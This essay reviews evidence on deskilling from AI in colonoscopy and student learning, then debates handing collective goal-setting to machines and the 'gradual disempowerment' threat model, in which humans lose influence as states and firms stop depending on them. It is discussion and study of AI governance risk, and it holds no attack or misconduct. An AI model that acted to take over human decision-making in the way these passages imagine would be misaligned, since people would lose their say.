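In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics used it only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

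This was not a randomised comparison. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but the patients may have differed in other ways. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

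The results with AI switched on are a further reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still fewer than before the software arrived, although earlier trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another, that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at finding adenomas without it.

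Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no deskilling among doctors in Norway who used AI during colonoscopies. Their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

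| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The study wasn't a direct repeat of the Polish one, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The less experienced doctors also had many months to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss. With only 13 doctors, the study can't rule out a modest decline among the experienced ones either.

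### Students with a chatbot

An advantage of experiments with students is that researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils. It took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with about 50 classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, while others used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions.

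During practice, the plain chatbot raised grades by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. When the researchers took both away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI. The tutoring version largely prevented this harm.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in adults within 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without help. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants stay in the study, lowering their group's average. In the second experiment, the researchers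 selected people using a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap was smaller, with 71 per cent for those who had used AI and 77 per cent for the others.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without access on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference could more easily be due to chance.

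The way people used AI probably explains much of the disagreement. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting problems right, whereas the undergraduates could earn more by learning more. Of the undergraduates who used AI, 61 per cent only collaborated with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9 per cent only had it do the work for them. Their essays got much better marks at first, but a week later, without AI, that advantage had gone. People in both experiments chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more diligent.

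Tutoring systems have mixed results too. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* reports that in a 2026 trial, a chatbot tutor raised homework scores but not exam scores in a course on mathematical proof. By contrast, *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students to human tutors, AI tutors or unrelated videos, and reports equivalent gains from human and AI tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. The AI tutors planned lessons around each student's mistakes without ever seeing the questions on the final test.

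### Ban, choice or design?

None of these studies supports a general ban. In the Norwegian clinics, AI helped less experienced doctors find more polyps, and a ban would have denied their patients that benefit. But if the Polish result is right, using AI only some of the time could be worse than not using it at all. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients, and that AI raises this to 34 per cent but lowers their unaided rate to 22 per cent. A clinic that uses AI on every patient gains six percentage points. One that uses it on a quarter of its patients finds adenomas in only 25 per cent, and would have to use it on half to get back to 28 per cent.

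A hospital could respond by scheduling regular practice without AI and checking whether doctors' unaided results decline. Aviation has a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The drawback for hospitals is that some patients would get an examination without the software's help so that their doctor stays in practice. That is easier to justify if the software sometimes fails than if it is always available.

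Letting schoolchildren decide for themselves whether to use AI is risky, because people may not notice that they are learning less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* reports that pupils in the Turkish experiment who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, though the American undergraduates who used it judged its effect fairly accurately. A school can choose a chatbot that gives hints and hold exams without AI, but it can't stop pupils from using a plain chatbot at home. An adult who no longer cares about being able to do fractions can reasonably let a machine do them.

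Personal choice works better for activities with constitutive value. If one person sends a robot to the beach, nobody else's holiday is any worse. The exceptions are cases where someone else makes the choice. Anna's brother can't tell whether she wrote her apology, so he depends on her honesty. A care home resident can refuse to talk to a robot, but that helps her little if the home has already cut the staff who used to talk to her. Protecting her choice would mean requiring the home to keep enough staff to offer human company, even after machines take over the lifting and washing.

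## Should machines decide what humanity aims at?

A care home resident can decide for herself whether to talk to a robot, but her country's spending on care isn't hers alone to decide. Wolfram considers giving everyone an AI system that follows its owner's principles. He thinks this might work for some purposes, but that people who share surroundings would still have to make some decisions together. Both of Horgan's questions apply to these decisions. A machine that made them would be setting goals, and Moor thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values.

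The machine would not need final goals of its own. If people asked it to work out what they want, it would be at step 3 of the five-step scale, no matter how much power its answers had. The question is therefore whether people should hand over this task, even to a machine that tries only to serve them.

### Why a machine might do it better

People's preferences are often inconsistent. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, gives the example of someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. Voters can be similarly inconsistent about taxes, hospitals and public debt. The largest language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested rarely had circular preferences. A machine could also compare a new case with thousands of old ones without fatigue or favouritism. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson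 argues that people are so selfish, closed-minded and incompetent that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI systems that really served human interests.

But judgements can be consistent and still be wrong. A government that always followed GPT-4o's ranking of Japanese lives above American ones would be worse than one that followed it half the time.

A better reason for delegation is that people have often been wrong about what to aim at. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that racial segregation on buses was within living memory, and asks whether our practices will look barbaric in a few years. If so, a machine that gave people what they want today would preserve their mistakes.

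### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they were wiser and better informed. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

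To extrapolate Fred's volition, the machine would work out what he would choose if he knew the relevant facts, had more time and ability to think, and were more like the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, the machine should ignore his wish to kill. It would also imagine people developing together, because Fred's views would turn out differently if he formed them alone.

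The machine would do this for everyone and act where the results agreed. It would consider how strong and clear preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Where people still disagreed, it would mostly leave them alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the machine should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely instead of guessing. It should also replace itself if people would, on reflection, want a different procedure.

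Nobody knows how to build this, and Arbital describes it as far too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a machine smarter than people. The designers would also still have to make choices about ends. People may reach different conclusions about eating meat depending on which side's arguments they hear first, so the designers would have to decide which order counts, or how to combine the results. And if some standards form only while people compare real alternatives, as Fourati and colleagues argue, there may be no settled wish for the machine to find. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, because he wants the machine to keep the options open and wait where humanity's wishes depend on decisions it hasn't made yet.

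### Government by essay

Wolfram described a simpler arrangement to the journalist Katherine Mangu-Ward in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024). In a "promptocracy", every citizen writes a short essay about how they want the world to be. An AI system reads all the essays, and the government asks the system what to do whenever it has to make a decision. Wolfram offers this as a thought experiment. He adds that government is already an attempt to make something like a machine, with people as its parts.

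An essay can express much more than a vote, such as why a citizen wants a new hospital and what she would give up for it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), language models can already analyse thousands of detailed public responses and show where people agree and which trade-offs they find hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* predicts personal assistants that learn a citizen's political views and advise her how to vote. Both uses leave the final decision with people.

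The essays would not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Suppose a town of 100 people can build a bypass along either of two routes. With the northern route, 99 people would each gain 10 points, but one person, whose house is in the way, would lose 100. With the southern route, 60 people would each gain 5 points and the other 40 would each lose 5. An AI system that adds up the points would choose the northern route, by 890 to 100, while one that minimizes the largest individual loss would choose the southern route. Citizens could say in their essays which rule they prefer, but they would disagree about that too, and the system would need a further rule for combining their answers.

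Wolfram reaches much the same conclusion in his 2023 essay. He thinks that AI could "tune up" democracy but that it offers no fundamentally new way to make collective decisions, because people would still have to supply the principles.

### Don't voters already defer to experts?

One argument against delegation is that self-government is valuable apart from its results. Deseret News objects to replacing human policymakers with AI because democracies exist to give people a sense of equality as well as to meet administrative goals. Tasioulas also thinks it matters how an institution reaches its decisions. Yudkowsky writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

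A defender of delegation can reply that voters already leave most decisions to others. Central banks set interest rates, courts strike down laws, and a single voter among 50 million has almost no influence. So self-government can't require citizens to make every decision themselves. But in many countries parliament sets the central bank's inflation target and can change it, and voters can vote parliament out. A machine that worked under the same conditions would be no more objectionable than a central bank. The objection still holds against a machine that set its own targets and that voters couldn't remove.

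Promptocracy falls somewhere in between. If citizens could rewrite their essays every year and switch the system off, they would keep a good deal of control. But they would address their arguments to the machine and no longer need to persuade one another.

Another worry is *moral deference*, which means accepting someone else's moral judgement without understanding the reasons for it. A pill works just as well for a patient who knows no pharmacology. But if citizens simply accept a machine's judgement that their country owes much more to future generations, they won't know how far the duty extends or be able to explain it to a pensioner whose income falls as a result.

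People also take moral views from priests, parents and courts, often without being able to defend them. But someone can usually give the reasons for those views, and someone else can dispute them. The same could be true of a machine's views if people could follow its reasons. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to their present self. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. If it were long, he would not understand his own extrapolated wish.

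Yudkowsky suggests that the distant wishes of our wiser future selves should have more power to stop things than to start them. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This seems a sensible limit on deference, although vetoes can also do harm. People might die if the machine blocked a vaccine for reasons nobody could understand.

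Mistakes about goals are also hard to detect. Everyone can see from prices when a central bank misses its inflation target, but if the target itself is wrong, the bank can hit it every year and still do harm. Wolfram sees a similar problem with an "AI constitution", a set of principles for machines that run much of the world. People can patch their legal systems when a law has bad consequences, but a machine that simply applies its constitution has no way to recognise such consequences as a flaw.

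People could check the machine's conclusions, but Arbital points out that programmers who review the results could reject the ones they dislike, and Yudkowsky's proposal is partly meant to keep programmers from imposing their own values. If they also kept changing the procedure until the results looked right, they would probably stop at the first version whose remaining flaws they couldn't see.

Arbital's article itself cited a proposal with a hidden flaw. Bostrom had suggested resolving moral disagreements through bargaining, with a randomly chosen party deciding everything if the talks failed. Suppose that 99 per cent of people want a good future, worth 1 point to each of them, and 1 per cent want to torment everyone else, which would be worth −100 points to each victim. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01 points. That is worse than nothing,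 so the majority would do better to give the tormentors all the world's resources in return for being left in peace. Yudkowsky accepted this criticism, made by Thomas Cederborg, in a 2023 note, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the proposal.

Human institutions also choose wrong aims, and they upheld slavery for thousands of years. But enslaved people could resist, critics could publish, and the first countries to abolish slavery showed that it could be done. A single machine that set everyone's aims would leave fewer such chances to notice a mistake. Wolfram told Mangu-Ward that he considers a society of AIs more stable than a single ruling AI.

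### How aims could shift without anyone choosing

No country is run as a promptocracy, but Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as already changing democratic government bit by bit, largely without people's notice or consent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could eventually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through such changes, even if no machine ever tried to seize power.

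Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving them. People do it deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and they also do it without intending to, because institutions need them. A state needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to, so it has reason to educate and listen to them. They think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

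A government could stop depending on its people for tax revenue. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep people healthy and productive. If companies replaced their staff with AI systems, one job at a time, wages would fall, profits would rise, and the government would tax the profits instead.

Suppose a government used to collect $70 billion of its $100 billion yearly revenue from taxes on people's work, and now collects only $10 billion that way. A general strike that stopped all human work for a month would once have cost it at least $5.8 billion in taxes, but would now cost it about $0.8 billion. Good schools also add less to its revenue. If the government uses the tax on AI profits to pay everyone an income, people may live comfortably, but they depend on the government more than it depends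 on them, because it can threaten to cut their payments and they have little tax to withhold. Elections may continue, but the government risks less by ignoring voters between them. If machines have also replaced police officers and soldiers, fewer people could refuse an order to break up a protest.

The companies in this story want lower costs, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. The government wants to replace lost revenue. Nobody decides that citizens should matter less, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked without getting past step 2, but the state still ends up serving different aims.

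Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and are often less responsive to everyone else. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income from sources other than taxing citizens. Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still work and pay high taxes.

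Being needed also does less to ensure good treatment than the argument implies. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and used violence to get it. People gain influence from their work only if they can withhold it, so the argument applies best to countries where workers are already free to strike, leave or organise.

### Would people lose power, or only most people?

Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control if AI systems did what their owners wanted. He argues that when machines do all the work, the income goes to their human owners. Even if machines earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few capital owners, executives and officials. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power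 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a gradual change would give people time to deal with problems as they appeared, with help from AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit objects to answers that pass the problem from one institution to another, such as relying on the state to correct the economy or on culture to correct the state. All of these institutions would depend less on humans at the same time. For example, taxing machines to support people works only while the state still wants to support them.

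Davidson's objection is convincing about the small group at the top, who would have the power and the motive to protect themselves. But it offers little reassurance to everyone else. If a few dozen people who own or command the machines decide a country's aims, nearly all its citizens have lost their say, whether or not humanity as a whole has.

Formal authority may not keep even those at the top in control. The British tax authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. People did notice English kings losing their power, though. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him.

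Jedlička's main objection to gradual scenarios, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that they leave out conflict of this kind. He argues that they treat technology as the force that drives history and include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He counters that people interpret what is happening and organise against it. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI alone could cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*.

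Illinois's ban on AI therapy and California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone are small examples of such resistance. Jedlička is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is incomplete, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest. They argue that protest would become less effective as states needed people less and could use AI to predict unrest. If both are right, the timing of resistance matters a great deal. A strike against automation can succeed while employers still need the strikers, but the same strike ten years later may put no pressure on them. This also counts against Davidson's advice to wait until the problems appear.

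### Judging automation one task at a time

An army of 100,000 soldiers might automate 1,000 posts a year. Each year's change could save lives and money, and no single year's change would be enough to let the government ignore a mutiny. After 95 years only 5,000 soldiers would be left, and the army could fight without them. Someone who assessed each year's change separately could approve all 95 without ever considering whether the government should have an army that can't refuse orders.

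Judging tasks separately can therefore miss harm that comes from automating many of them together. This principled objection is a reason to monitor the combined effect of automation as well, but not to reserve any particular job for a human. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. A government could also publish the share of its revenue that comes from people's work, and legislators could agree in advance on a level at which they would review citizens' powers.

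Some tasks also give people more influence than others. If a tax office kept 1,000 clerks to copy figures that a machine copies better, citizens would gain almost nothing, because the government could dismiss the clerks whenever they caused trouble. Human soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd protect citizens far more, even if machines are better shots.
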